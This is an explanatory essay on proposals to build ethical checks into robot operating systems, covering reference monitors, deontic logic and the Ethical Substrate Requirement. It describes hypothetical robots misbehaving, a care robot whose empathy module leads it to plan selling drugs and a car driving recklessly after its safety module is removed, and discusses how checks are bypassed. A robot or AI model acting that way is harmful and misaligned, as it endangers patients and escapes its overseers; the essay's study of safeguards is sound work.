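# Building ethical checks into a robot's operating system

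## Background: robot software, kernels and reference monitors

An ethical layer in a robot's operating system is proposed software that would check every action before the robot carries it out and every new program before it runs, and block whatever breaks a set of ethical rules. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord argued in a 2015 book chapter that every robot operating system must contain such a layer, which they called the Ethical Substrate Requirement. The idea is attractive because many people write software for a single robot, and a rule in the layer would apply to all their programs, including those written later, whereas a rule inside one program applies only to that program.

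Security engineers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1970s. Operating systems control which programs may read which files, and engineers have fairly exact requirements that such a check must meet before anyone should rely on it. To apply these requirements to the ethical layer, one first needs to know how a robot's software fits together and where a check could be placed.

### How a command reaches a motor

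Suppose a care robot in a nursing home is about to hand a resident a cup with her evening pills. The top layer of its software consists of applications, including a planning program that has calculated the next step, which is to move the gripper holding the cup to the bedside. The planner sends a message with a target position for the gripper to another program, the arm controller. The message travels through the middleware, which is software that sits between the applications and the operating system. On a robot, its main job is to carry messages between programs. The arm controller converts the target into a series of joint angles and sends these, also through the middleware, to a device driver, which translates them into the bytes that this make of motor accepts.

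In a typical arrangement the driver cannot access the hardware directly either. It makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system that controls access to hardware and memory. The kernel checks whether this program may write to this port. If it may, the bytes go down a cable to the motor unit. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) points out that such units can contain computers that exchange data with the main processor but are too small to run the full robot software. One of these computers sets the current that moves the arm.

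The command loses most of its meaning between the planner and the motor. The planner's data describe a resident, a cup and a bedside, but only a dozen bytes for a port pass through the kernel. An engineer with the motor's manual could work out from those bytes that the command turns the third joint by four degrees, but not whether the gripper holds pills or a knife.

Despite its name, the Robot Operating System (ROS), the best-known robot middleware, is not an operating system in the traditional sense, as Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009) say in *ROS*, the paper that presented it. An operating system starts and stops processes and divides the processor's time among them. ROS leaves that work to the ordinary operating systems of the robot's computers and adds a communications layer on top. Sobol (2009), in *A look at Robot OS*, quoted the project's own term, "meta-operating system", which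 it used because ROS offers services one would expect from an operating system, such as device control and message-passing. *AUTOSAR AP and ROS 2 Collaboration Framework* (2025) likewise describes the successor, ROS 2, as middleware that sits below the applications and above a separate operating system. This was still true of the twelfth release of ROS 2, which came out in May 2026. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* lists Ubuntu 26.04 and Windows 11 as its main platforms. Anyone who wants to put a check "in the robot's operating system" therefore has to say whether that means ROS or the Linux or Windows kernel underneath, because the two have access to very different information.

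A ROS system consists of many software modules that someone can add to the robot or remove from it. (ROS programmers call a running module a node.) A module publishes messages under a topic, a name such as "map", and any module that needs those messages subscribes to the topic. Several modules can publish to the same topic, and publishers and subscribers generally hold no information about one another. A programmer can add a module to a running robot by starting a process, without changing anything else. Quigley and colleagues count this among the system's most powerful features, which is surely true for research.

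Putting rules in one ROS program may not be enough to constrain a robot. Suppose the planner contains careful rules about where the arm may go. A second program, started later, can publish arm targets to the same topic, and the arm controller will treat both programs' targets alike. The first version of ROS had no built-in protection against this. In ROS 2, as Macenski and colleagues explain, designers can configure policies that define who can communicate about what, so they could bar the second program from the topic. But the middleware enforces these policies, so if the kernel lets the second program open the motor's port directly, it can send commands to the motor without going through ROS.

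### The reference monitor

The standard for a check that programs cannot bypass comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force needed people with different security clearances to share one computer. It had previously relied mainly on a barrier around the machine, with everyone inside cleared to the highest level. That defence fails on a shared machine because the attacker may be a legitimate user who writes programs to seize control of the operating system. The study's expert panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised references.

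The study pictures the list as a matrix. Each row belongs to a subject, meaning a user or program that acts. Each column belongs to an object, the thing acted upon, and the cell holds the permitted operations. For the care robot, a corner of the matrix might look like this (the entries are invented):

| | Medication record | Arm motor port | Driver's program file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | read | none | none |
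| Arm driver | none | write | none |
| Nurse's charting program | read, write | none | none |
| Software updater | none | none | replace |

The reference monitor is not limited to documents. The study's example listed devices alongside files, and Anderson saw no restriction on the variety of situations the idea could cover. It can also apply to a robot's motors and to the installation of new software.

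A list of permissions has no effect unless a mechanism enforces it, and the study sets three requirements for that mechanism. An example using the medication record illustrates the purpose of each. Suppose a bug or an attacker causes the planner to try to change the dose in the record. The matrix lets the planner read the record but not write to it, so the mechanism should refuse the change.

The mechanism must always be invoked. If the check sits in the routine that opens files, but a backup routine writes to the disk without it, the planner can change the dose by calling the backup routine, even though the check works correctly whenever it runs. Anderson's real example was the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. To read or write files, however, the program had to call the system's supervisor,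 most of which ran in a state that suspended the memory check. While the supervisor worked for a program, it was in effect an extension of that program without the memory restriction. The study allows some programs to escape the check, but they then become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. The usual name for this first condition is complete mediation, from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* states it as the principle that every access to every object must be checked for authority.

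The mechanism must also be tamperproof. If the planner can write to the memory that holds the matrix, it can gain access without bypassing the check. It changes its own entry from "read" to "read, write" and then makes an ordinary request, which the check approves. The record of that request would look normal.

Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A check that always runs, and that nobody has altered, may still contain a mistake. For example, it might mishandle file names above a certain length, and the medication record might have one. Even thorough testing isn't enough to rule out such mistakes, according to the study. Owners of computer systems had already hired "tiger teams" to break into them, and no known team had failed. Anderson argued that even if a team did fail, that would show only that this team had found no flaw, and the security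 of the system would remain unknown. Confidence requires an analysis that covers every case, and people can do that only for a small mechanism. GCOS III, with its supporting software, had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

The study states that the reference monitor depends on the assumptions that the system has correctly identified its users, that the hardware works, and that somebody guards the machine. An Air Force computer centre could supply the guards, but a robot in a private flat has none.

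### The trusted computing base

The US Department of Defense (1985) turned these ideas into official criteria for rating computer systems, the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, or Orange Book. It repeats the three requirements and adds the term "trusted computing base" for all the protection mechanisms in a system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce its security policy. These mechanisms have to be trusted, but the policy still holds if a program outside the base is faulty or hostile. In the care robot, the processor, the kernel and the stored matrix all belong to the base. The planner is outside it if the kernel works correctly, so nobody needs to trust the planner with the medication record.

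The designers wanted the trusted computing base to be as simple as its functions allow, because a mistake anywhere inside it can break the policy. The Orange Book warns that confidence in the base gets harder to justify as the amount of code in it grows. It applies this to systems whose makers added security afterwards. In these systems the base is spread too widely for a thorough analysis, so evaluators have to rely on tests, and the systems can earn only the lower ratings. This is a serious argument for building any kind of check in from the start. Later designers followed the advice about size in separation kernels, which do little more than keep programs apart, and in seL4, a kernel whose developers proved its code correct.

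The Orange Book acknowledges that the policy for an embedded system, meaning a computer built into a larger device such as a robot, may concern things that make sense only at the application level. The application software may then have to enforce the policy, and the relevant parts of that software join the trusted computing base. A kernel can enforce "Do not write to this port", but it has no records of the residents and doses in a rule like "Do not give this resident a second dose". The code that keeps track of them is likely to be far larger than a table of permissions.

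For secrecy, the policy itself turned out to be simple enough for mathematics. In the Bell–LaPadula model, which the Department of Defense presents as the leading example, every subject *s* and object *o* carries a security level *L*. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all the other's special categories. The core of the model is two conditions:

- *s* may read *o* only if *L(s)* dominates *L(o)*;
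- *s* may write to *o* only if *L(o)* dominates *L(s)*.

The second condition stops a program from copying a secret into a public file. A theorem then shows that if the system starts in a secure state and each permitted step keeps it secure, no sequence of these steps can make it insecure. This result depends on each decision being a comparison of two labels, which people attach. If a clerk marks a secret file as public, the mechanism will enforce the wrong label.

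### Permission by proof

The idea of applying formal proof to a robot's ethics arose separately at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) in Troy, New York. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot perform only actions it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. Such a logic has operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. People first select an ethical code and translate it into formulas, then add general truths about time and action and particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. In their example, two robots look after two patients in intensive care. One robot could switch off a patient's life support to obtain organs for five other people, and the other could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. Only one of four candidate codes allowed a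 proof that both patients would receive proper care. If the reasoning yields no verdict, the robot suspends its behaviour and consults human overseers. The group later developed the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), a richer logic in which rules can also refer to events and to what an agent believes or intends. Bello later oversaw a project for the US Office of Naval Research that RPI's *Teaching Robots Right From Wrong* describes as an attempt to give autonomous robots a sense of right and wrong.

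The 2006 rule that a robot may act only on a proof works like a good file permission. Both follow Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse anything that isn't explicitly allowed. In the hospital example, though, Bringsjord and colleagues assume, as one of their formulas, that the robots carry out their strictest obligations. The proof shows what happens if the robots obey the logic, but it doesn't make them obey. On a robot where any new module can send commands to the arm, that requires an enforcement mechanism such as a reference monitor.

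It is unclear whether an operating system can enforce an ethical rule as it enforces a file permission. To decide whether a program may use a file, the kernel needs the program's identity, the file's name and the operation, all of which it has at the moment of the call. To decide whether a robot is wrongly delaying a painkiller, a check would need to establish whether the patient is in pain, whether the arm's next movement will deliver the drug, and why the robot is waiting. The amount of computation also differs. A file permission takes one table look-up, whereas Bringsjord and colleagues expected up to four million formulas for a domain such as a hospital. They thought automated provers could cope, but listed speed among the remaining problems.

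## The case for an ethical layer inside the operating system

The Rensselaer group's 2006 proposal did not explain what would make a robot obey the proposed logic when other programs can also move the robot's arm. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2015) argued that the ethical reasoning has to be part of the operating system, underneath every program that can issue a command. They thought ethical control placed anywhere else would be "at best dangerously brittle". Their two stories about the future make a good case for this, and their small worked example in formal logic supports it well once its mistakes are corrected.

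### Two parables

In one story, set in 2084, a medical company called Illium Health runs a large fleet of humanoid care robots on an operating system called Robotic Substrate. Some of these robots look after dying patients. An internal study finds that the robots' lack of empathy shortens patients' lives, which reduces profits, so Illium buys a "deep-empathy" module, COLT, from a start-up. The chief robotics officer sees no ethical or physical risk in the module and approves it quickly. Robots like these once ran under logic-based ethical controls, but those were expensive and disappeared after a financial collapse.

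One robot with the new module cares for a historian in his forties who has leukaemia and at most three months to live. His six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets when he dies. The robot finds an old television drama among his belongings, in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT classifies this as the right action in the present case and instructs the robot to do the same, which would mean selling the drug to recovering addicts in Illium's own care.

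Nobody in this scenario intends harm. The start-up knows about simulated emotions, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out that the makers of such a module have neither the expertise nor a business reason to build general ethical reasoning into it. The makers also can't know which other modules a customer's robot will run or which patients it will meet.

In the other story, NATO has fitted all its military robots with excellent ethical controls, installed above the level of the operating system. A well-funded terrorist organisation steals a robot, deletes the controls and uses the machine for its own purposes. The thieves could do this because the controls, though they had worked perfectly until then, were programs like any others.

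The stories require the layer to have different properties. To stop the care robot, it has to check what all the other modules do. It can stop the terrorists only if they can't remove it, and moving it into the operating system isn't enough to ensure that, because a skilled enough thief can replace the operating system too.

### The requirement and the layer's two jobs

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two possible futures for Robotic Substrate. In Future 1, the operating system contains only shallow rules against obvious and immediate harm, such as one that stops the robot from firing a loaded gun aimed at a person. COLT's plan easily passes these rules. In Future 2, the operating system contains a deep ethical reasoning system, the ethical substrate, which must sanction every action the robot plans, including actions that result from modules added later. The Ethical Substrate Requirement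 is meant to bring about Future 2 by requiring such a substrate in every robot operating system. The substrate must sit between the robot's sensors and actuators and any higher-level cognitive system, even if that system has its own ethical controls.

The argument for putting ethical checks in the operating system is roughly that a general-purpose robot runs modules from many makers, each of whom knows only their own product. Some harms arise only when particular modules run together, so somebody has to check the combination, and the check must also apply to modules that nobody has written yet. The operating system is the one piece of software that every robot has and that every module needs to reach the motors. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say they were partly inspired by the security mechanisms that ordinary operating systems already apply to all applications. Their more direct model was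 the formal verification of kernels such as seL4.

Most of this is plausible. The last step is the most doubtful, because a kernel handles every motor command but, as with the pill cup, has almost none of the information needed to judge whether the command is ethical.

The substrate approves both the robot's actions and changes to its software, such as adding, deleting or updating a module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord first say that the substrate should "ideally" approve software changes, but when they later assess their own system, they treat both kinds of approval as part of the requirement.

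Approving an action and approving a new module are very different jobs in practice. The robot needs approval for an action while it is working, perhaps with a patient about to fall, so the substrate must answer quickly. It has a particular action to evaluate, though, and can use all of the robot's current information. Approving a module can take all night if necessary, but the substrate must use only a description of the module to evaluate everything it might ever cause the robot to do, in situations that haven't come up yet. A mistake about a module can also lead to years of bad actions instead of a single one.

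Either job might have stopped the drug scheme, but both would have been difficult. When Illium installed COLT, the substrate would have had to predict that an empathy module could lead to drug dealing if a patient was poor enough. Later, it would have had to recognise the scheme from a series of actions such as buying chemicals, heating a flask and handing somebody a packet, any of which a nursing robot might do for a good reason.

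### Obligation and permission in standard deontic logic

To make the check precise, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use standard deontic logic, a simple system that they chose for ease of explanation. It starts from plain statements such as "the robot gives the pills" and combines them with the usual connectives: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", and ⇒ for "if … then". It then adds operators for duties:

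- Ob(p) means that p is obligatory.
- Im(p) means that p is impermissible. It is short for Ob(¬p).
- Op(p) means that p is optional, that is, neither obligatory nor impermissible. It is short for ¬Ob(p) ∧ ¬Im(p).

Two theorems of this logic matter for the argument. The symbol ⊢ means that whatever follows it has a proof.

- Ob(p) ⇒ ¬Ob(¬p)
- If ⊢ p ⇒ q, then ⊢ Ob(p) ⇒ Ob(q)

The first theorem rules out conflicting duties, so a robot that must give the pills isn't also obliged to withhold them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mistakenly explain it as the claim that if something is obligatory, its negation is optional, which would leave a robot with a duty to give the pills free not to give them. If giving the pills is obligatory, withholding them is forbidden, because Im(¬p) is short for Ob(¬¬p), which is equivalent to Ob(p).

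They explain the second theorem as saying that if p "causes" q, and p is obligatory, then so is q. This is also too loose, because the theorem requires a proof of p ⇒ q, not just a causal connection. Suppose the robot must give a sleeping patient her pills, and doing so will wake her. It doesn't follow that the robot has a duty to wake her. If she slept through it, the robot would have done nothing wrong.

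Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that standard deontic logic is problematic and mention Chisholm's paradox, a puzzle about what one should do after failing in a duty. The paradox can arise for the care robot. The robot ought to give the pills. It ought to be the case that, if it gives them, it records them as given. If it doesn't give them, it ought not to record them as given. This evening it didn't give them. In standard deontic logic, the first two statements imply that the robot ought to record the pills as given, and the last two imply that it ought not to, which the logic treats as a contradiction. A checker that looks for contradictions would therefore report a problem with the rules after an ordinary lapse, even though the rules are sensible.

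### Testing modules separately and together

In this scheme, each module M has a four-part description, ⟨M_OB, M_OP, M_IM, KB_M⟩. The first three parts list the module's obligatory, optional and forbidden states. The last is a knowledge base, a set of statements about the module's capabilities and knowledge. The robot has its own knowledge base about the world, KB_Robot. In Future 2, it also has its own lists of duties, options and prohibitions, R_OB, R_OP and R_IM.

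A module may work in any way, even "by throwing darts at a wall", as long as it has a description. The description can come with the module, or software might construct it automatically. The claim that every module can have an accurate logical description is a strong one, especially for neural networks. Even for ordinary programs, the makers of modules may have to write the descriptions that the ethical check depends on, yet the argument for the substrate began from the observation that these makers lack the expertise and the motive to think about ethics.

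In Future 1 somebody may still test each module by itself. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that this is precisely the approach of the 2006 paper by Bringsjord and colleagues, so they are criticising the group's own earlier work. Suppose the module has a duty Ob(s) and a prohibition Im(p). The test checks whether doing s would make the forbidden p obligatory:

KB_Robot ∪ KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM ⊢ s ⇒ Ob(p)

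The symbol ∪ joins the lists into one set of premises. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that this test is equivalent to checking whether the same premises lead to a contradiction, but that isn't quite right. Together with Im(p), the formula s ⇒ Ob(p) implies only ¬s, which means that the robot fails to do its duty s, not that the premises contradict each other. The two tests become equivalent if we also assume that the robot always does what it is obliged to do.

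The test in Future 2 is global. The substrate joins the robot's knowledge and rules with the descriptions of all installed modules, M, N and so on, and checks whether the whole set leads to a contradiction, for which the symbol is ⊥:

KB_Robot ∪ R_OB ∪ R_OP ∪ R_IM ∪ (KB_M ∪ M_OB ∪ M_OP ∪ M_IM) ∪ (KB_N ∪ N_OB ∪ N_OP ∪ N_IM) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

Both tests work on descriptions of modules, so they are mainly for approving changes. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord don't give a separate test for a single action, but one could presumably add "the robot does a" to the premises and rerun the global test.

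### The drug-selling example, line by line

The worked example is a simplified version of the care-robot story. A robot is working with a poor patient. It has an information-gathering module called GEN, which forms statements about the world, and the empathy module COLT. These are the premises:

| Where it comes from | Statement |
|---|---|
| COLT's duties | Ob(take-care-of-needs) |
| GEN's knowledge | needs-money |
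| GEN's knowledge | ¬other-legal-activity |
| Robot's knowledge | take-care-of-needs |
| Robot's knowledge | (take-care-of-needs ∧ needs-money) ⇒ give-money |
| Robot's knowledge | give-money ⇒ have-money |
| Robot's knowledge | have-money ⇒ (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) |
| Robot's knowledge | sell-drug ⇒ illegal-act |
| Designers' prohibitions | illegal-act |

The reasoning then runs as follows:

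1. The robot takes care of the patient's needs, and the patient needs money, so the robot gives the patient money.
2. To give money, the robot must have money.
3. If it has money, it got it by selling drugs or by some other, legal activity.
4. No other legal activity is open to it, so it sells drugs.
5. Selling drugs is an illegal act, so the robot performs an illegal act.
6. The designers have forbidden illegal acts.

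Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that both modules pass when tested separately, but that the automated theorem prover SNARK finds the inconsistency when given all the premises.

Line 5 and the prohibition in line 6 don't contradict each other in standard deontic logic. Line 5 means that the robot performs an illegal act, and the prohibition, Ob(¬illegal-act), means that it ought not to. Both can be true, just as someone can steal a bicycle even though stealing is forbidden. Standard deontic logic has no rule for inferring "the robot does this" from "the robot ought to do this", and it shouldn't have one, because nobody could then use the logic to describe wrongdoing.

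One way to get a contradiction is to assume that the robot keeps all its rules. Each duty Ob(p) then becomes the plain statement p, and each prohibition Im(p) becomes ¬p. The prohibition on illegal acts becomes ¬illegal-act, which contradicts line 5. This contradiction is useful because it shows that the robot can't keep all its rules if everything in the descriptions is true. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably had something like this in mind, since they list "illegal-act" without an operator and include "take-care-of-needs" among the facts.

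Two duties can also contradict each other, but only if the robot's statements about the world are treated as axioms, so that "take-care-of-needs ⇒ illegal-act" has a proof. By the second theorem, the duty to take care of the patient's needs then implies a duty to perform an illegal act, which conflicts with the duty not to. But "the patient needs money" is now also an axiom, so the same theorem implies that the patient *ought* to need money. Assuming that the robot keeps its rules gives a contradiction without this absurd result.

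Another problem is that the example is supposed to show the danger of adding COLT, but the reasoning above never uses COLT's duty. Line 1 needs only the statement "take-care-of-needs", which is already in the robot's own knowledge base. A robot with GEN and no empathy module would fail the global test for the same reason.

The remedy is simple. One removes "take-care-of-needs" from the robot's knowledge base, so that the robot takes care of the patient's needs only because COLT makes it a duty. If the robot keeps its rules, the possible combinations then come out like this:

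| Premises tested together | Result |
|---|---|
| Robot's knowledge, prohibition, COLT | Consistent: the patient may not need money, or the robot may have a legal way to earn it |
| Robot's knowledge, prohibition, GEN | Consistent: nothing commits the robot to meeting the patient's needs |
| Robot's knowledge, COLT, GEN | Consistent: the robot sells drugs, and no rule forbids it |
| All of these | Contradiction |

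This corrected version strongly supports the case for a global check. COLT and GEN are each harmless on their own, even when tested against the prohibition. Only a single checker with all the information can detect the problem.

The corrected example also shows that one check at installation isn't enough, because GEN learns that the patient needs money only after the robot has started work. If Illium installs both modules in January and the historian arrives in March, the premises are consistent until March. The substrate would have to repeat the test whenever the robot's knowledge changes, or catch the drug sale when it checks the robot's actions.

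The result also depends on what the premises include. In a footnote to the parable, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that COLT might invent a new drug, equally addictive but not yet covered by any law. If this drug is added to the example as another source of money, no premise makes selling it illegal, so the contradiction disappears and the robot can go ahead. The checker can also make the opposite mistake. A human nurse would probably call a social worker, but the premises omit that option, so the checker would report a conflict even though a decent solution exists.

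### Repairing a contradiction

If the substrate finds a contradiction while somebody is installing a module, it can discard the module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that this won't always be the right response, because an existing module may be safe until a new one arrives. In the corrected example, suppose Illium installed COLT first and GEN second, and GEN came with its information about the patient. The substrate would discard GEN, restoring consistency only by removing the information that the patient was poor.

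They therefore suggest repairing the premises instead. The substrate first isolates a minimal set of premises that leads to the contradiction. It then searches for a consistent set that requires the fewest additions, deletions and changes to the original. Finally, it applies the corrections to the modules. They offer this as only one possible definition of a minimal repair and point to similar methods for inconsistent databases.

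The corrected drug example has eight premises, and deleting any one of them restores consistency, so there are eight single-edit repairs. One deletes COLT's duty to meet the patient's needs, which is presumably what Illium would want. Another deletes the prohibition on illegal acts, after which the robot may sell drugs. A third deletes the statement that the robot has no legal way to earn money, so the robot can assume that it has one. Counting edits gives no reason to prefer any of these repairs to the others.

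In the example as printed, the count favours the wrong repair. Deleting the prohibition removes the contradiction with a single edit, whereas deleting COLT's duty doesn't remove it, because "take-care-of-needs" is also in the robot's knowledge base.

To prevent this, the designers would have to specify which premises the substrate may change. They could protect the robot's own prohibitions completely and let GEN's statements about the world change only when there is new evidence. In the corrected example, the substrate could then give up COLT's duty but not the ban on illegal acts. The robot's general knowledge, such as the statement that selling drugs is illegal, would need the same protection as GEN's observations.

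A fixed ranking of rules isn't always right. A robot may need to break a locked door to get a patient out of a burning room, and a strict ban on damaging property should give way in that case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede in a footnote that forbidding all illegal acts "may not always be proper". Someone has to decide in advance which rules outrank which, an ethical question that can't be settled by a consistency test.

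After the substrate has found a good repair, it still has to change the module. Deleting a line from COLT's description doesn't change COLT's program, which will go on issuing the same instructions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that correcting the program would require running the translation from program to logic in reverse, but they don't explain how.

### The system the group had built

The chapter also describes a working project that joined ethical reasoning to DIARC (Distributed Integrated Affect, Reflection and Cognition), an existing robot architecture. The US Office of Naval Research funded it, and the Rensselaer group worked on it with researchers at Tufts and Brown universities. Information from DIARC passes through an "ethical stack" of four layers, each slower and more powerful than the one below it.

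The lowest layer uses fast, shallow reasoning to check whether a situation calls for ethical reasoning. It is modeled on UIMA, the software framework IBM used for its quiz-playing system Watson. If ethical reasoning is needed, the next layer looks for a similar past case and tries to reach a decision by analogy. If the analogy isn't convincing enough, a third layer reasons in DCEC, the group's own logic of events, beliefs and obligations.

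The top layer adds conditional logic, so the robot can reason about what would have happened if things had been different. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example "If Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived." The ordinary connective ⇒ can't express this, because it makes an if-then statement true whenever the "if" part is false. Since Jones was not more empathetic, the statement would be true whether or not Smith thrived.

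DCEC also gives a much more detailed version of COLT's duty. In standard deontic logic the duty is just Ob(take-care-of-needs). In DCEC it becomes:

∀t: Moment  Ob(I*, t, ⊤, happens(action(I*, take-care-of-needs(patient)), t))

The formula means that at every moment t, and under all conditions, I myself am obliged to see to it that I take care of my patient's needs at t. The robot uses the symbol I* to refer to itself. The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that always holds, and a designer can replace it with a narrower one, such as "if the robot has not given the pills". Conditional obligations are the usual way to resolve puzzles like Chisholm's.

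Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this system does not meet their own requirement. They require every plan, action and change to the robot's software to pass through the ethical layer, but DIARC can call on the ethical stack only when the stack classifies a situation as ethically charged. In Anderson's terms, the check is not always invoked. If the shallow bottom layer fails to flag the purchase of some chemicals, the powerful logics above it are never used. The project shows that this kind of ethical reasoning can be connected to a robot, but it provides no evidence that the reasoning can work as a layer no program can avoid.

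Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots, so it could build only high-level modules, which a hospital's IT staff or an enemy hacker could switch off. They considered this satisfactory for military use in the near term. Besides access, they wanted to formally verify the substrate and to represent emotions in their logic. Although an empathy module causes the trouble in the story, they think empathy is a large part of why people avoid hurting each other, and they call their approach "admittedly deficient" without it.

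### Robots that act against their own judgement

The idea of ethics at the level of the operating system is closely related to the same group's earlier work on *akrasia*, the philosophers' word for acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. In *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof*, Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and colleagues (2014) begin with a man who knows he ought not to drink until he passes out, sincerely wants not to, and does it anyway. They worry that a badly engineered robot could behave similarly.

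Lecture slides by Bringsjord and Giancola (2019), *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, give the group's definition, which has eight conditions. Suppose a care robot ought to stay with a resident who is in pain, but has a goal of finishing its round on time. Leaving her is akratic if:

1. the robot believes that it ought to stay;
2. it desires to leave;
3. leaving means not staying;
4. it knows this;
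5. at that moment, its desire to leave overrides its belief that it ought to stay;
6. it leaves;
7. it leaves because of the desire;
8. at some later time, it believes that it ought to have stayed.

"Desire" and "override" have purely mechanical meanings here when applied to a robot. The group says it found the fifth condition humbling because it couldn't capture the surge of emotion people feel when they give in to temptation. The group demonstrated the model with two real robots faced with the temptation to violate the principles of just war.

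This work strengthens the case for the ethical layer. A robot can contain the right rule, and even reason correctly from it, but still do the wrong thing because a different module controls the motors at that moment. To prevent this, an ethics module must be able to block the action, not just add its conclusion to those of the other modules.

DCEC's rules of inference, which are printed in the slides, can help explain the contradiction in the drug-selling example. Under one rule, an agent intends to fulfil an obligation if it has the obligation, believes that it does, and believes that the condition for it holds. Under another, an agent that intends an action perceives the action as it happens. Together with the rules that perception gives knowledge and that what an agent knows is true, these imply that the robot carries out every duty it recognises. A robot that knowingly fails in a real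 duty therefore produces a contradiction in DCEC, though not in standard deontic logic. Taken literally, however, the rules leave hardly any room for an akratic robot whose duty is real, which is the kind of robot the 2014 work was meant to describe.

The akrasia model treats the robot as a substrate on which people install modules. Bringsjord and Giancola repeat the stipulation that the substrate is immutable, meaning nobody can remove or modify it, and the comparison of the substrate to an operating system. An immutable substrate would satisfy Anderson's demand for a tamperproof mechanism, but the model assumes immutability without including a way to achieve it. Makers of operating systems also routinely correct mistakes in them, whereas a mistake in an immutable substrate would remain for the life of the robot. The 2015 chapter seems to allow for updates, since its substrate certifies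 changes instead of ruling them out.

### Self-driving cars

In 2016 Bringsjord and a colleague extended the argument to self-driving cars. They imagine a car with a module that prevents it from combining excessive speed with reckless lane changes. The IT division of a police force removes the module so that officers can use the car to chase criminals. Later the car's software calculates that it can achieve something very valuable by driving this way, and nothing stops it. If the rule had been in the operating system, the car would not have run any module that conflicted with it.

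The police in this story, unlike thieves or careless suppliers, have a legitimate reason to drive fast. A rule that nobody could remove would have prevented their chases too. They needed an exception for chases, which would have required someone with the authority to change the substrate.

The same work considers which ethical theory the cars should follow and gives a strong reason against act utilitarianism, the view that an action is obligatory exactly when it produces the most utility of all available actions. A car could nearly always do something more useful than take its owner to work. Millions of connected cars would constantly detect such opportunities, so a strictly utilitarian car would keep abandoning its passengers' plans. In deontic logic terms, hardly any action would be optional, and an ethical layer that enforced the theory would block almost every ordinary trip.

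A layer with only simple prohibitions has the opposite weakness. In a tabletop test in the Rensselaer laboratory, a small self-driving car saved a figure of Bert from *Sesame Street* by bumping another car off its path. The researchers considered this the car's obligation, but a flat ban on collisions would have prevented it.

The proposal would also be expensive. Bringsjord and his colleague concluded that carmakers would have to rewrite their operating-system code from scratch, and they acknowledged that companies often want to keep their existing unverified software.

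### The group's work since 2020

The publication list of the RAIR Lab (2022), the group's laboratory at Rensselaer, includes a follow-up chapter from 2018, "Ethical Operating Systems", which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote with three others. None of the titles from 2020 to September 2022 mentions operating systems. Several concern ethical reasoning under uncertainty or when sources disagree. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider a group of artificial agents, many of them robots, that report their findings to an "adjudicator", which has to solve an ethical problem even when the reports are inconsistent.

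A working robot will often receive conflicting information, which complicates the global test. For instance, one sensor may register a patient in bed while another registers the bed as empty. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the substrate can't simply reason from both reports. It also can't treat every contradiction as evidence of an unethical module, or it would raise an alarm whenever a sensor failed. The robot has to decide which report to accept before the ethical check or as part of it, and either way this adds to the software that people have to trust.

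### Ethics modules as device drivers

A different scheme keeps the ethical rules in modules but makes the robot depend on them. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, Ashby proposes a catalogue of ethics modules for areas such as first aid, child care, traffic rules, tax law and the rules of engagement in war. A robot would treat them like device drivers. Ashby's example is a robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads. It needs a module for each activity that is valid in its legal jurisdiction. If a module is missing, the robot automatically loses the ability to do that activity. A central authority would issue the modules, and the law would require all autonomous AI systems to include and obey them.

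This reverses the arrangement in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's chapter, where the modules need checking. It has two advantages. The authority can replace a module when the law changes, which it couldn't do with an immutable substrate. A thief also gains nothing by deleting a module, because a military robot couldn't fire without its rules of engagement.

Ashby's scheme still needs low-level enforcement, because a mechanism underneath the modules must disable the gun when the gun-law module is missing or forged. Anyone who can remove that mechanism can use the gun. The mechanism could be much simpler than a substrate that reasons about ethics, since it would only have to check that the right module is present and valid before switching on a device.

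The care robot is a harder case for this scheme. A gun is a separate device that the robot can lock. To make and sell methamphetamine, the care robot would use the same hands, eyes and voice it uses to nurse its patients, and it would presumably have a valid medical module throughout.

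## The view that a kernel can only rule out certain acts

Engineers of secure and safety-critical systems hold that a small trusted layer can guarantee that a machine never does certain things, but can't guarantee that it does what it ought to do. The layer also can't enforce a rule that depends on information it doesn't have. This would explain why it is easier to lock a robot's gun than to stop the robot from selling drugs with its hands. If they are right, an ethical substrate could enforce only part of ethics, however well its makers built it.

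### Faults of commission and omission

Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether a small, verified kernel could guarantee properties other than security, especially safety. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that certain "faults of commission" will not occur. A fault of commission is doing something one shouldn't, such as driving a robot's arm into a resident, whereas a fault of omission is failing to do something one should, such as helping her up after a fall.

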